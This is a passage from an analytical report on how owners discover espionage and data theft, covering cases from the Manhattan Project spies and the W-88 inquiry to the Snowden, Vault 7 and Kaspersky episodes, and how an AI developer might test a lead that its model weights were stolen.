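The experts wrote up their conclusions in two pages in September 1995. The Department of Energy's intelligence office gave the pages to the CIA but never to the FBI. On 31 October the office's officials briefed the FBI without inviting any of the weapons designers. The Review Team's chapter *The Predicate* found that this briefing misrepresented the experts' conclusions. The government has censored much of the chapter, but the readable parts show that China had obtained more limited information than the FBI believed and that many more people could have leaked it.

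This mistake made the list of suspects too short. The department's inquiry concentrated on Los Alamos, where designers had worked on the W-88 warhead. But the warhead was in service, so the Navy, contractors and other laboratories also had information about it. An FBI cable from October 1995 reported that the leak could not be limited to "any particular laboratory or organization". An expert told agents much the same in September 1996, and they recorded what he said but did not follow it up.

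The FBI opened a full investigation on 30 May 1996 and focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos whom it had investigated before. The Review Team concluded that for almost three years the FBI "investigated the wrong crime". A 1997 CIA paper on China's nuclear weapons should have made the FBI question its briefing, but the paper came with an appendix in which the FBI had repeated the mistaken account, which could look like independent confirmation.

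Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving the W-88 design to China. In December 1999 they charged him with 59 counts of mishandling weapons files he had copied at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, much of it in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the others, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. His copying of the files was not evidence that he had leaked the information in the Chinese document.

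The FBI began to investigate the wider group of possible sources only in 1999. By then the publicity had warned whoever was responsible, and at least 11 years had passed since the leak.

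## Leaked files and spies inside the thief's network

The W-88 evidence began with a single document that a walk-in gave the CIA. By the 2010s, intelligence services kept their target lists, progress reports and stolen files on computer networks, where one employee or intruder could copy thousands of records at once.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret American and British documents in 2013. Unlike the defectors described so far, he gave his material to the press rather than to another state. Vetrov's papers and Mitrokhin's notes went to governments, which could decide whether to tell the owners of the stolen technology. Companies that appeared in Snowden's documents learned of a theft from reporters or the news, at about the same time as the public.

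### Source code from Huawei

In March 2014, *Der Spiegel* and the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had broken into the computers of Huawei, a Chinese company that was then the world's second-largest maker of network equipment. According to Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014), the operation, code-named Shotgiant, began in early 2009. The NSA copied a list of 1,400 customers and internal documents used to train engineers. It also gained access to the company's email archive and the source code of some products. Software companies closely guard source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, because anyone who has it can see how the product works.

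Huawei routed its employees' email through a central office in Shenzhen, where the NSA had entered the network. The agency could read much of the company's email from January 2009 onwards, including messages from its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei. One NSA employee wrote that the agency had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it". *Der Spiegel* did not report which products' code the NSA had accessed or how much it had copied.

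In its documents, the NSA gave two reasons for the operation. Many of the people it spied on used Huawei equipment, which it wanted to learn how to break into. It also feared that Huawei's networks would help China collect signals intelligence, though the documents do not show whether it had found any evidence of that. Sanger and Perlroth (2014) pointed out in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* that American officials had meanwhile blocked Huawei from business deals because they feared it would build back doors into its products.

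The NSA apparently wanted Huawei's code mainly to get into other people's networks, rather than to copy the product as Soviet collectors did. Caitlin Hayden, a U.S. government spokeswoman, told *Der Spiegel* that the United States does not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. The reported documents don't contradict her, but journalists saw only what Snowden had taken, and he may not have had records of everything the NSA did with the code.

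Huawei condemned the NSA on 24 March 2014, according to Asia Society's *Huawei Official Sees 'Watershed' Moment for Worldwide Cyber-Security Rules* (2014). Its spokesman Bill Plummer had given *Der Spiegel* a more careful answer, beginning "If it is true". He did not claim that Huawei had found the intruders itself. If Huawei had not, it learned of the operation about five years after it began. Chinese intelligence may have known earlier, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

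### SIM-card keys from Gemalto

A mobile phone's SIM card holds a secret encryption key, and the phone company keeps a copy. The phone and the network use the key to identify each other and encrypt what passes between them. Someone who has stolen the keys can record phone signals from the air and decode them without leaving a trace on the network, and can also decode signals recorded before the theft. Gemalto, a company registered in the Netherlands, made about two billion SIM cards a year. It loaded keys onto the cards and sent each phone company a file with the matching copies.

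The Intercept (2015), an American news website, reported on 19 February that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had stolen such keys with the NSA's help. It based the story on Snowden's documents and published 11 of them. GCHQ had searched the email of people at phone companies and SIM makers for technical terms that suggested they handled keys, then intercepted files of keys sent between companies.

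GCHQ tested the method between December 2009 and March 2010. In one two-week period, its staff read the email of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys that they could match to phones in ten countries. In another two-week period, they watched only six email addresses and obtained 85,000 keys. By June they had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia, and *The Intercept* estimated that the agency collected millions of keys in three months of 2010. GCHQ also claimed on a slide that it had planted malicious software on several Gemalto computers, adding, in *The Intercept*'s rendering, "We believe we have their entire network".

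Gemalto's security staff started looking for the intrusion when The Intercept contacted the company, and at first they found no trace. Six days after the article, the company published its findings (Gemalto, 2015). In June 2010 it had caught someone trying to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July 2010 someone posing as Gemalto had sent a phone company emails with a malicious attachment. Gemalto had warned the phone company and the authorities at the time but could not identify the attackers. After comparing these incidents with the leaked documents, it concluded that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened".

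Gemalto therefore learned something different from the leak than Huawei did. It had known for more than four years that skilled attackers were trying to get in. Snowden's documents pointed to a likely culprit and a motive, which gave Gemalto reason to re-examine two old incidents. It had no direct proof that British or American spies were behind either one, so the connection is still an inference.

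#### How many keys

Gemalto denied that the attackers could have stolen keys from it on a massive scale. It said they had reached only its office networks, where it did not store keys, and that by 2010 it normally sent key files to customers through a secure system. GCHQ's automated collection had failed against Pakistani phone companies, and Gemalto confirmed that it had been using the secure system with those companies.

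Gemalto also checked the documents against its own records and found that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the 12 phone companies on GCHQ's lists. One of the four was the Somali company, so the 300,000 Somali keys could not have been Gemalto's. GCHQ had also listed Gemalto factories in Japan, Colombia and Italy that did not exist at the time. A thief's records can therefore be wrong about the victim. GCHQ's staff may also have exaggerated their results to impress their superiors.

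Gemalto made a weaker argument when it noted that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table, about 2 percent, came from SIM makers. Each exchange is a file, which can hold an enormous number of keys. In 2011 Gemalto sent Deutsche Telekom 450,000 cards in one shipment, and 38 files of that size would contain about 17 million keys. Nothing suggests that the intercepted files were so large, but the 2 percent figure does not show that the losses were small. GCHQ's statistics also covered only three months of 2010, and in 2011 the agency was still trying to get into Gemalto's French headquarters.

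Outside specialists doubted that Gemalto could know what it had lost. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), Ronald Prins, a co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, said that nobody could properly examine such a complex network in six days. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union thought Gemalto had only asked its security team what attacks it had noticed, a method that would not reveal the successful ones. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, rejected the company's claim that stolen keys would not work against newer 3G and 4G networks. Gemalto had a reason to reassure people, since its market value had at one point fallen by about half a billion dollars after the first article.

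The evidence shows at most that GCHQ stole a very large number of SIM keys from the industry and tried hard to steal Gemalto's. The number that came from Gemalto is unknown. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, said the company would not sue because its conclusions were difficult to prove in court. Customers could act without that proof, and Deutsche Telekom immediately changed the encryption on its Gemalto cards.

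### The CIA's own hacking tools

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote software for breaking into foreign computers. One of its developers, Joshua Schulte, fell out with a colleague, and managers moved him to another branch in March 2016. In April they caught him restoring his own access to a project he had left, warned him, and took away his administrator rights. But he had secretly kept another way in, and on 20 April 2016 he used it to copy the developers' archives from the backups, then deleted hundreds of log files. This is the prosecutors' account, given in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

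Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. WikiLeaks began releasing them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA did not know until then that anyone had taken them.

The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) found that the developers' network, unlike the agency's main network, did not record what its users did. Developers shared administrator passwords, and the center had no effective controls on removable storage devices. If a hostile state had received the files and kept them secret, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of most data on the CIA's other specialised networks.

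Owners rarely admit so directly that they would probably have missed a theft. This admission is also more credible than most statements by victims, because the task force wrote it for the agency's leaders and had no share price to protect. The public has the report only because prosecutors used it as evidence at a trial. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes how the senator then got a redacted extract from the Justice Department.

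Even after publication, the task force could not work out how much Schulte had taken. It estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and tried to narrow the range by studying what WikiLeaks had published. WikiLeaks had released older versions of some tools, although newer versions that were easier to use were kept separately in the Gold folder. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. The task force concluded with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder.

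The reasoning is sensible but assumes that WikiLeaks published the best material it had. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive and could have held back the newer tools. A state that had stolen the tools would have published nothing, leaving the CIA with no basis for an estimate.

Once the CIA knew of the theft, investigators quickly found a suspect. The FBI interviewed Schulte and searched his apartment that same month. Investigators had much better clues than in the Fuchs or W-88 cases, since few people had worked on the system and managers had already caught one of them, Schulte, misusing his access. That incident was a warning, but it did not show that he had stolen anything. A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in July 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

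### Israel inside Kaspersky's network

Leaks depend on someone who wants the public, or at least a journalist, to see the files. A spy service that finds other intruders in a network it has broken into may keep what it saw secret or share it with an ally. Israeli intelligence reportedly shared what it saw with an ally after breaking into Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company whose antivirus software about 400 million people used.

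Antivirus software must be able to read every file on a computer, and it sends suspicious ones to the company for analysis, so someone who controlled it could search customers' computers for secrets. American officials had worried for years that Russian intelligence might do this with Kaspersky's software. Steven Hall, a former head of Russian operations at the CIA, said he had "the gravest concerns". The NSA did not allow its staff to use the software at work, partly because the agency had itself exploited antivirus programs to spy.

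The *New York Times* reported in October 2017 that Israel had given the NSA evidence to support these suspicions, including screenshots and other documents (also published by the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets*, 2017). After entering Kaspersky's network in 2014, Israeli officers watched Russian government hackers use the company's access to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The Russians had obtained classified files that an NSA employee had taken home against the rules and stored on a computer with Kaspersky's software installed. Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017) noted that the *Washington Post* was reporting the same story.

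In this account, the NSA could not detect the theft of its files from its own network because the files were on an employee's home computer. The Russians knew what they had taken but not that anyone was watching. Israel could see part of the operation only because it had broken into the company in the middle.

Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy and searched its records for the incident. It published a summary, Kaspersky Lab (2017), and a longer account, *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. The company found a matching case but explained it differently.

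| | Press reports, mostly from unnamed officials | Kaspersky Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 2015 | September to November 2014 |
| Why the software collected the files | Russian hackers used it to look for American secrets | It recognised NSA hacking tools as malicious software |
| What happened to the files | Russian intelligence obtained them | The company deleted them within days |
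| Other intruders in Kaspersky's network | Russian hackers may have used its access without its knowledge | None found except those it discovered in 2015 |

Kaspersky had been studying hackers it called the Equation Group, which many outsiders believed was the NSA. In September 2014 its software found some of the group's tools on a computer in the Baltimore area and sent an archive file to the company. The archive also contained source code and four documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted. The company added that the computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a back door, so other people could have stolen the files directly from the computer.

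Kaspersky and its accusers agree that its software copied classified NSA material from a home computer, but they disagree on whether Russian intelligence then got it. The company's records can show why the software collected the archive, but they are poor evidence that nobody else saw it. According to the *New York Times*, Israeli hackers had been in Kaspersky's network since 2014, and the company noticed them only in mid-2015, when an engineer was testing a new detection tool. Kaspersky could have missed another intruder too, and it could no longer examine the archive.

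The case against Kaspersky has a different weakness, since outsiders cannot examine the screenshots and almost everyone who described them did so anonymously. An Israeli officer watching Kaspersky's analysts hunt for NSA malware might also have mistaken their work for a search for NSA secrets, as Kaspersky's report suggested. That mistake would not explain the claim that the hackers sent what they found to Russian intelligence systems, which is the most important part of the Israeli evidence and the hardest for the public to check. Fortune (2017) reported that the NSA declined to comment on Kaspersky's review.

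In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 90 days to remove Kaspersky's software, largely because of what Israel had learned. The order does not prove that the software was used to steal these particular files. The department also cited a more general risk, that the Russian government could exploit the software with or without the company's help.

The timing is also uncertain. According to Kaspersky's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* article dated the theft to 2015 and its discovery to spring 2016. If Kaspersky's own date is right, the delay was about a year and a half. Either delay is short compared with most of the older cases, but the NSA found out that quickly because an ally decided to share what it had seen. Israel had its own interests. The same intruders had spied on targets in the United States and were particularly interested in Kaspersky's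 research on NSA and British hacking. If Israel had chosen to keep its access secret, the NSA might have learned nothing.

### Files from a contractor and a hacker's machine

Chinese documents have leaked too. In February 2024 someone anonymously posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for China's police and intelligence agencies. The files included contracts, chat messages between employees and lists of victims. Such a contractor needs to advertise its results to win business, so it produces sales documents as well as operational ones. It can exaggerate in the sales documents, so a victim named in one is only a lead that needs to be checked.

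In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published an article by two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg, who had broken into computers used by a hacker attacking South Korean organisations. They released the data they found, which included records of attempts to steal passwords from the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a South Korean military agency, and source code for the foreign ministry's email system. The code's presence there was strong evidence that somebody had copied it, but it could not show when or how the hacker got it.

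South Korean officials learned of at least part of the spying a few weeks before the *Phrack* article appeared. The National Intelligence Service announced in October 2025 that it had found out in July about intruders in Onnara, the system that civil servants use to handle government documents. The intruders had used stolen credentials and had been able to read material there for almost three years, from September 2022 until July 2025. It is unclear whether the authorities found the intruders themselves or someone who had already seen the hacker's data tipped them off.

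The leak revealed more about what the hacker did than about who he worked for. Saber and cyb0rg attributed the machine to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. Other researchers saw signs that its user was Chinese, and the National Intelligence Service did not confirm the North Korean attribution.

### Whose thefts leak

A theft can come out this way only if the thief's files reach someone willing to reveal them. Huawei and Gemalto learned of American and British operations against them because Snowden exposed those operations. His documents would have revealed nothing to a company that had lost the same kind of secrets to a service whose staff stayed loyal. Counting the cases in leaked files would therefore make the NSA and GCHQ look like the most active thieves of the period, partly because their operations were the most exposed.

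An intelligence service's files are more likely to leak when many employees and contractors have wide access to them. A leaker also needs a way to reach journalists or foreigners and some hope of avoiding severe punishment. Private contractors such as i-Soon may guard their files less carefully than the agencies that hire them. As a result, contractors' leaked files reveal some Chinese operations, while the agencies' own operations may stay hidden.

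A leak also has to include the right files. Snowden left the NSA with his documents in 2013, but the press did not report that Huawei was a victim until March 2014, or Gemalto until February 2015. Journalists needed time to understand the documents and chose which stories to publish first. Other victims may appear in files that nobody has published, or only under code names that reporters could not match to a company.

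Intelligence services also learn from their losses. The CIA task force recommended tighter controls on hacking tools and criticised the agency for being slow to monitor users on its specialised networks. Such measures would help prevent another theft like Schulte's. In a service that steals technology, they would also make it harder for employees to copy the records of what it has stolen.

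## Whether the owner is told, and what it can then check

Huawei and Gemalto learned of the operations against them from journalists. When an intelligence service gets the evidence first, its government decides whether the owner hears about the theft, and officials may have good reasons to keep quiet.

### What a government can do with the evidence

A warning lets the owner look for the spy, improve its security and work out what a rival now knows. But the owner's response can also alert the thief. If a company suddenly moves an engineer to another job or locks down a file store, the intelligence service behind the theft will wonder how the company found out, and may look for the source of the warning.

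| Choice | What the government gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | The owner can limit the damage | The owner's reaction exposes the source |
| Prosecute | Punishment, and perhaps a confession that reveals more thefts | A trial reveals secret evidence, or fails without it |
| Watch the suspect | Evidence for a court, and the names of accomplices | The theft continues |
| Deceive the thief | The thief wastes money and distrusts what it has stolen | The thief notices, or the altered goods harm someone else |
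| Stay silent | The source keeps reporting | The owner keeps losing secrets |

The altered goods of the Farewell case depended on help from American companies, so deception doesn't always keep industry in the dark.

Some officials have stopped a suspect without explaining why. In 1944 Army intelligence saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, meet a known Soviet agent. The Army called him up for active duty and sent him to Alaska instead of charging him, because a criminal charge would have drawn attention to the bomb project, according to *8 Spies Who Leaked Atomic Bomb Intelligence to the Soviets* (Pruitt, 2021). Britain gave John Cairncross, a former civil servant who confessed to MI5 in the 1960s, immunity in exchange for information.

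Prosecution is easier when the evidence doesn't depend on a secret source, because prosecutors can show it to a jury without endangering an agent abroad. For example, Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room.

The agency that runs a source can estimate how much a warning might harm its own work, but it is badly placed to estimate the harm from silence. The owner's engineers know whether a copied file is obsolete or contains next year's product, but asking them comes close to revealing the theft. An owner who hasn't heard of a theft can't complain about the decision to keep it secret, so a temporary silence can easily become permanent. MI5 neglected the Norwood case for almost five years.

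### Theodore Hall

Hall was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. In October 1944 he left Los Alamos for New York, supposedly to celebrate his 19th birthday with his family. According to Bunk, a website that republishes writing on American history, he and his friend Saville Sax each found a Soviet agent. The agents were sceptical until Hall showed them information about the bomb. He hoped a Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own. Sax became his courier.

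That November the KGB's New York office cabled Moscow about its new recruit, Hall, and gave his real name. It then called him by the cover name MLAD, Russian for "youngster". OSTI notes that an identification was certain when the message assigning the cover name could be read. The codebreakers eventually read the message about Hall.

Bunk says the Army's codebreakers identified Hall in 1949, while Pruitt says the FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s. Both may be right, since the codebreakers had to pass the name to the FBI before it could investigate. Either way, the government learned about Hall roughly five or six years after he started spying.

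The FBI couldn't use the message in court. Hatch explains that the Army had shared the decrypted messages on condition that the FBI neither made them public nor used them as evidence. Agents were supposed to treat them as "starter kits" for investigations that would produce other evidence.

FBI agents questioned Hall and Sax separately in Chicago in March 1951. Neither man confessed, and none of the atomic spies who had confessed the year before gave the bureau a case against Hall. Pruitt writes that without a confession, the FBI had to let Hall go to avoid revealing Venona to the Soviets.

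That explanation is weaker because Moscow already knew about Venona. American officials may not have known how much Philby had given away, but by March 1951 they had strong reasons to suspect Weisband. Secrecy still had some value, since a trial would have shown Moscow exactly which messages the Americans had read. The Army's condition also applied regardless of what Moscow knew.

Hall's family may have complicated the decision, because his brother Edward was a major in the US Air Force. *The Nation* found that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote to the head of the Air Force's investigations office about Edward in January 1951 and again on 27 March. The office told the magazine that it had no file on Edward and that a routine purge might have destroyed any records. The letters, as *The Nation* describes them, do not establish that the Air Force influenced the case against Hall. When Hall's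 name became public, the Justice Department and the FBI refused to discuss their handling of the case because the documents were still classified, according to "US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration" in *The Moscow Times*.

The owner was the American government, so there was no company to warn. Hall had left Los Alamos by the time the FBI questioned him, so keeping quiet was less dangerous than it would have been with Fuchs, who was still at Harwell when he was questioned.

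The CIA's director released the first Venona translations in July 1995. The *Washington Post* told Hall's story on its front page the following February, according to the Washington Examiner's *Outed from the Cold*. That was more than 51 years after he had approached the Soviets and about 45 years after his FBI interview. The NSA withheld some other people's names from the messages to protect their privacy, according to Benson's *The Venona Story*.

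### How a warning reaches a company

Governments now routinely warn companies about computer intrusions. In the United States, President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of 2013 told agencies to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and get them to those targets quickly, while protecting their sources. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, could receive classified reports if the government had authorised them to. The order also sped up security clearances for these operators' employees.

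To produce an unclassified version, analysts remove whatever would reveal how the agency that collected the intelligence got it. They may put a shorter text below a "tearline" in the original report, so that officials can pass on that part alone. The company might then receive an internet address and a date, but not the name of the foreign service or the reason for believing the report. The agency that collected the intelligence usually has to approve the wording. The warning often comes from an FBI agent or an official from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks.

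In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre does much of the work of warning companies. It is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. Its free Early Warning service alerts organisations that have registered their internet addresses and domain names, and draws partly on information that isn't public.

These arrangements suit an attack that is still visible on a network, because an analyst can match a suspicious address to a company and send an alert without explaining much. If a source inside a foreign intelligence service reports that the service received a certain file two years ago, that report is much harder to pass on. Few people in that service may know about the file, so the detail that would help the company search its records may also identify the source.

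The company has a similar problem once it receives the warning. If only its security chief has a clearance, the chief may not be able to tell the engineers who run the storage system why their records are needed. One of those engineers could also be the thief, and a broad search would alert the thief. The FBI had to limit its inquiries about Oscar Seborer's friends for much the same reason.

### What exists for AI developers

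By late 2026 the US government had several working arrangements with AI companies, but they mostly dealt with problems other than stolen weights.

CISA (2025) published a playbook that explains how companies in its cyber defence partnership can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses involving AI systems, and what CISA does with the reports. The playbook helps a company that has already noticed a problem.

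*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made it American policy to protect intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". Its main practical measure was a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House announced in July under the name Gold Eagle (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle, which passes checked reports of flaws to the people who can fix them (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). It may help a developer fix a flaw before a thief uses it, but its listed tasks do not include warning developers about thefts that have already happened.

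The government has disclosed the most about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. On 8 September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published a joint warning about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the warning listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

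So American agencies can release useful detail and name those they hold responsible. But distillation is an easy case for disclosure, because the distiller has to send its queries through the developer's own service, which keeps records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also already revealed such campaigns, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. Someone who runs stolen weights sends the developer no queries, so the only evidence of how the thief uses the model may come from a secret source.

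#### Promises to share more

In April 2026 the White House's science office promised to tell AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and the organisations involved. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* lists three other commitments, including helping companies coordinate their defences. The promise did not mention copied weights.

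The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is broader. Issued in June, it gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect America's most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. That wording lets an agency pass on a report about stolen weights but doesn't require it to, and the memorandum gives companies no legally enforceable right. The deadline passed in October, and the government has published little about the results. A classified annex may contain more specific instructions.

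The memorandum also directs the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States a priority for intelligence collection, which could matter more in the long run. American agencies had no such instruction when Gus Weiss raised technology theft in the early 1970s. This instruction could lead them to a stolen model, but it covers sharing findings with allies and does not mention the model's owner.

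#### Plans and proposals

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), similar to centres in banking and health care that let companies exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said there was still an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

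The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would create a confidential channel for developers to report attempts to extract their models and require a public list of the attackers. Just Security noted that the bill still had to pass both houses of Congress, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Although the title refers to model theft, the provisions Just Security describes concern extraction through queries. The channel would carry information from companies to the government.

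People outside government have proposed going further. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for a centre to combine intelligence on AI threats. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report's proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Under the 2013 order, that status could make it easier for developers to receive classified warnings.

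CISA might struggle to take on the work. An industry source told Axios in May 2026 that the agency was "at the table, not in the game" on AI security, and another said it lacked resources and leadership. In November it was missing from the White House's AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

Developers also hesitate to warn one another. Just Security reported that uncertainty about antitrust law had limited what they shared about distillation, even through their joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Companies in other industries worry about liability. The Department of Homeland Security's new council on infrastructure threats lacks the legal protections of its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A developer that receives a secret lead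 may therefore have to investigate it alone.

### Testing an old lead

Suppose that in October 2026 an official tells an AI developer that a foreign service has a file called kestrel-2-rc4. The file is 812 gigabytes, and the source connects it with March 2025. The official can't say who the source is or whether the source has seen the file.

The developer should start with its inventory of model versions, which should list each saved version's exact size, storage location, and dates of creation and deletion. In this invented case, the inventory shows that kestrel-2-rc4 existed in March 2025 and had 406 billion weights. The training system stored each weight in two bytes, so the file there was 812 gigabytes. The computers that served customers used a compressed version with one byte per weight, or 406 gigabytes. If the source is right about the size, the thief probably copied the file from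 the training system, which far fewer people could access.

This match doesn't prove that anyone took the weights. A name, a size and a date appear in an ordinary list of files, so an intruder who saw the list could have reported them without copying the model. The month could be when the thief copied the file or, as in the East German database, when the foreign service registered it, so the developer should also search several months before March.

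| Record | What would support the lead | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Version inventory | The name and size match a version that existed at the time | No version ever had that name or size |
| Version hashes | The source later supplies a matching hash | A mismatch weakens it only slightly |
| Access logs | An account read the whole file for no known reason | Every full read belongs to an approved job |
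| Transfer records | A matching amount of data went to an unknown destination | Complete records account for all large transfers |

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. The source has given no hash, so the developer can't test the stolen file directly. The developer can still use its own hashes to find identical copies that an employee stored under other names. If the source later obtains the hash of the foreign service's copy, a match with one of the developer's hashes would be almost conclusive. A mismatch would mean much less, because converting the weights to another format changes the hash but leaves the model usable.

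The access logs might show that three automated jobs and one engineer read the entire file between January and March. The developer can check the jobs against its work schedule and ask whether the engineer had a reason to read the file. But a good reason would not clear the engineer, and an intruder may have used the engineer's password.

Transfer records can show whether the data left. At one gigabit per second, 812 gigabytes takes about an hour and 50 minutes to send. A thief could instead send 27 gigabytes a day for a month, so investigators need to add up the traffic to each destination over weeks. A thief could also carry the file out on a portable drive, which leaves no network record, or alter the logs, as Joshua Schulte did at the CIA. Finding no suspicious transfers therefore weakens the lead only if the developer also recorded what its staff copied to drives and kept logs that the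 thief couldn't alter.

Suppose the developer deletes its logs after 12 months. The logs for March 2025 were gone by the end of March 2026, more than six months before the warning. The developer can still confirm from its inventory that the file existed and where the company stored it, but not who read it or whether it left the company's systems. It might recover something from backups, the cloud provider's bills or building entry records. If these show nothing, the lead is unresolved. If the developer then tells the official that it found no evidence of a theft, it should also explain that the main evidence was gone.

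Official advice on keeping logs allows for some delay in discovering an incident. In its memorandum M-21-31 of 2021, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in a searchable form and another 18 months in cheaper storage. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, but a developer that followed it would still have its March 2025 logs until September 2027. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, a 2024 guide from the Australian, American, British and other cyber security agencies, advises organisations to base the period on the risk to each system and warns that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover.

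Even 30 months would have been too short for most of the older leads. Investigators could match the messages about CHARLES to Fuchs because wartime papers and travel records still existed several years later. Keeping every network log for that long would be very expensive, but a developer doesn't need them all. The inventory, the hashes and a list of who read or copied each full set of weights would take up very little space compared with the models, and the developer could keep them for decades on a system that the model's engineers can't alter.

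## How long discovery took, and why the record understates it

An owner needs to keep such records longer if leads are likely to arrive late. The cases described so far give a rough estimate of the delay, but known cases alone make it look shorter than it is.

### Thirteen thefts and one programme

In the table, each case starts with the earliest theft that a document, a confession or a press report supports. If the evidence shows only that the thief had access to the secret, the case starts with that access. "State" means the government owned the secret, so there was no separate owner to tell. Both lags are in years from the start of the case.

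| Case | Start | First knowledge | Identification | Notice | Publication | Exposure lag | Lag to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA hacking tools (Schulte) | April 2016 | March 2017 | March 2017 | State | March 2017 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| NSA files on a home computer | September 2014 | Spring 2016 | Disputed | State | October 2017 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Alan Nunn May | 1943–45 | September 1945 | September 1945 | State | 1946 | 0–2 | 1–3 |
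| Gemalto's SIM keys | Early 2010 | By February 2015 | 2015 (probable) | February 2015 | February 2015 | 5 | 5 |
| Huawei's source code | Early 2009 | By March 2014 | By March 2014 | By March 2014 | March 2014 | 5 | 5 |
| Theodore Hall | October 1944 | 1949–51 | 1949–51 | State | 1996 | 5–6 | 51 |
| Karl-Heinz Schaab | Autumn 1989 | Late 1995 | Late 1995 | Not known | By 1999 | 6 | Up to 10 |
| W-88 warhead | By 1988 | 1995 | Never | State | 1999 | At least 7 | At least 11 |
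| Klaus Fuchs | Late 1941 | 1947–49 | 1949 | State | 1950 | 5–8 | 8 |
| Pierre Bourdiol | 1973 | 1981–83 | By 1983 | Not known | Not known | 8–10 | Not known |
| Oscar Seborer | December 1944 | November 1955 | November 1955 | State | 2019 | 11 | 75 |
| Jones Orin York | Mid-1930s | By April 1950 | By April 1950 | Not known | Not known | 15 | Not known |
| Melita Norwood | 1945 | 1965 | 1966 | Not known | 1999 | 20 | 54 |
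| *Line X as a whole* | *1970* | *1981* | *Does not apply* | *Varied* | *1982* | *11* | *12* |

Excluding Line X, the median exposure lag is six years using the longer figure for cases with a range, and five using the shorter. The lags run from under a year to 20 years. The four thefts of computer files all came to light within about five years. The median for the other nine cases is seven or eight years.

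Identifying the culprit usually added little time, because the evidence often included a name or soon led to one. In the 11 cases with a named culprit, the median time from the first theft to identification was also about six years. Publication took a median of eight years in the 11 cases with a known date, and the longest delay was about 75 years.

The dates when owners learned of the thefts are the hardest to find. Among the thefts from companies and other separate owners, this date is available only for Huawei and Gemalto. It isn't clear when, or whether, anyone told York's employer about the aircraft secrets or the research association about Norwood.

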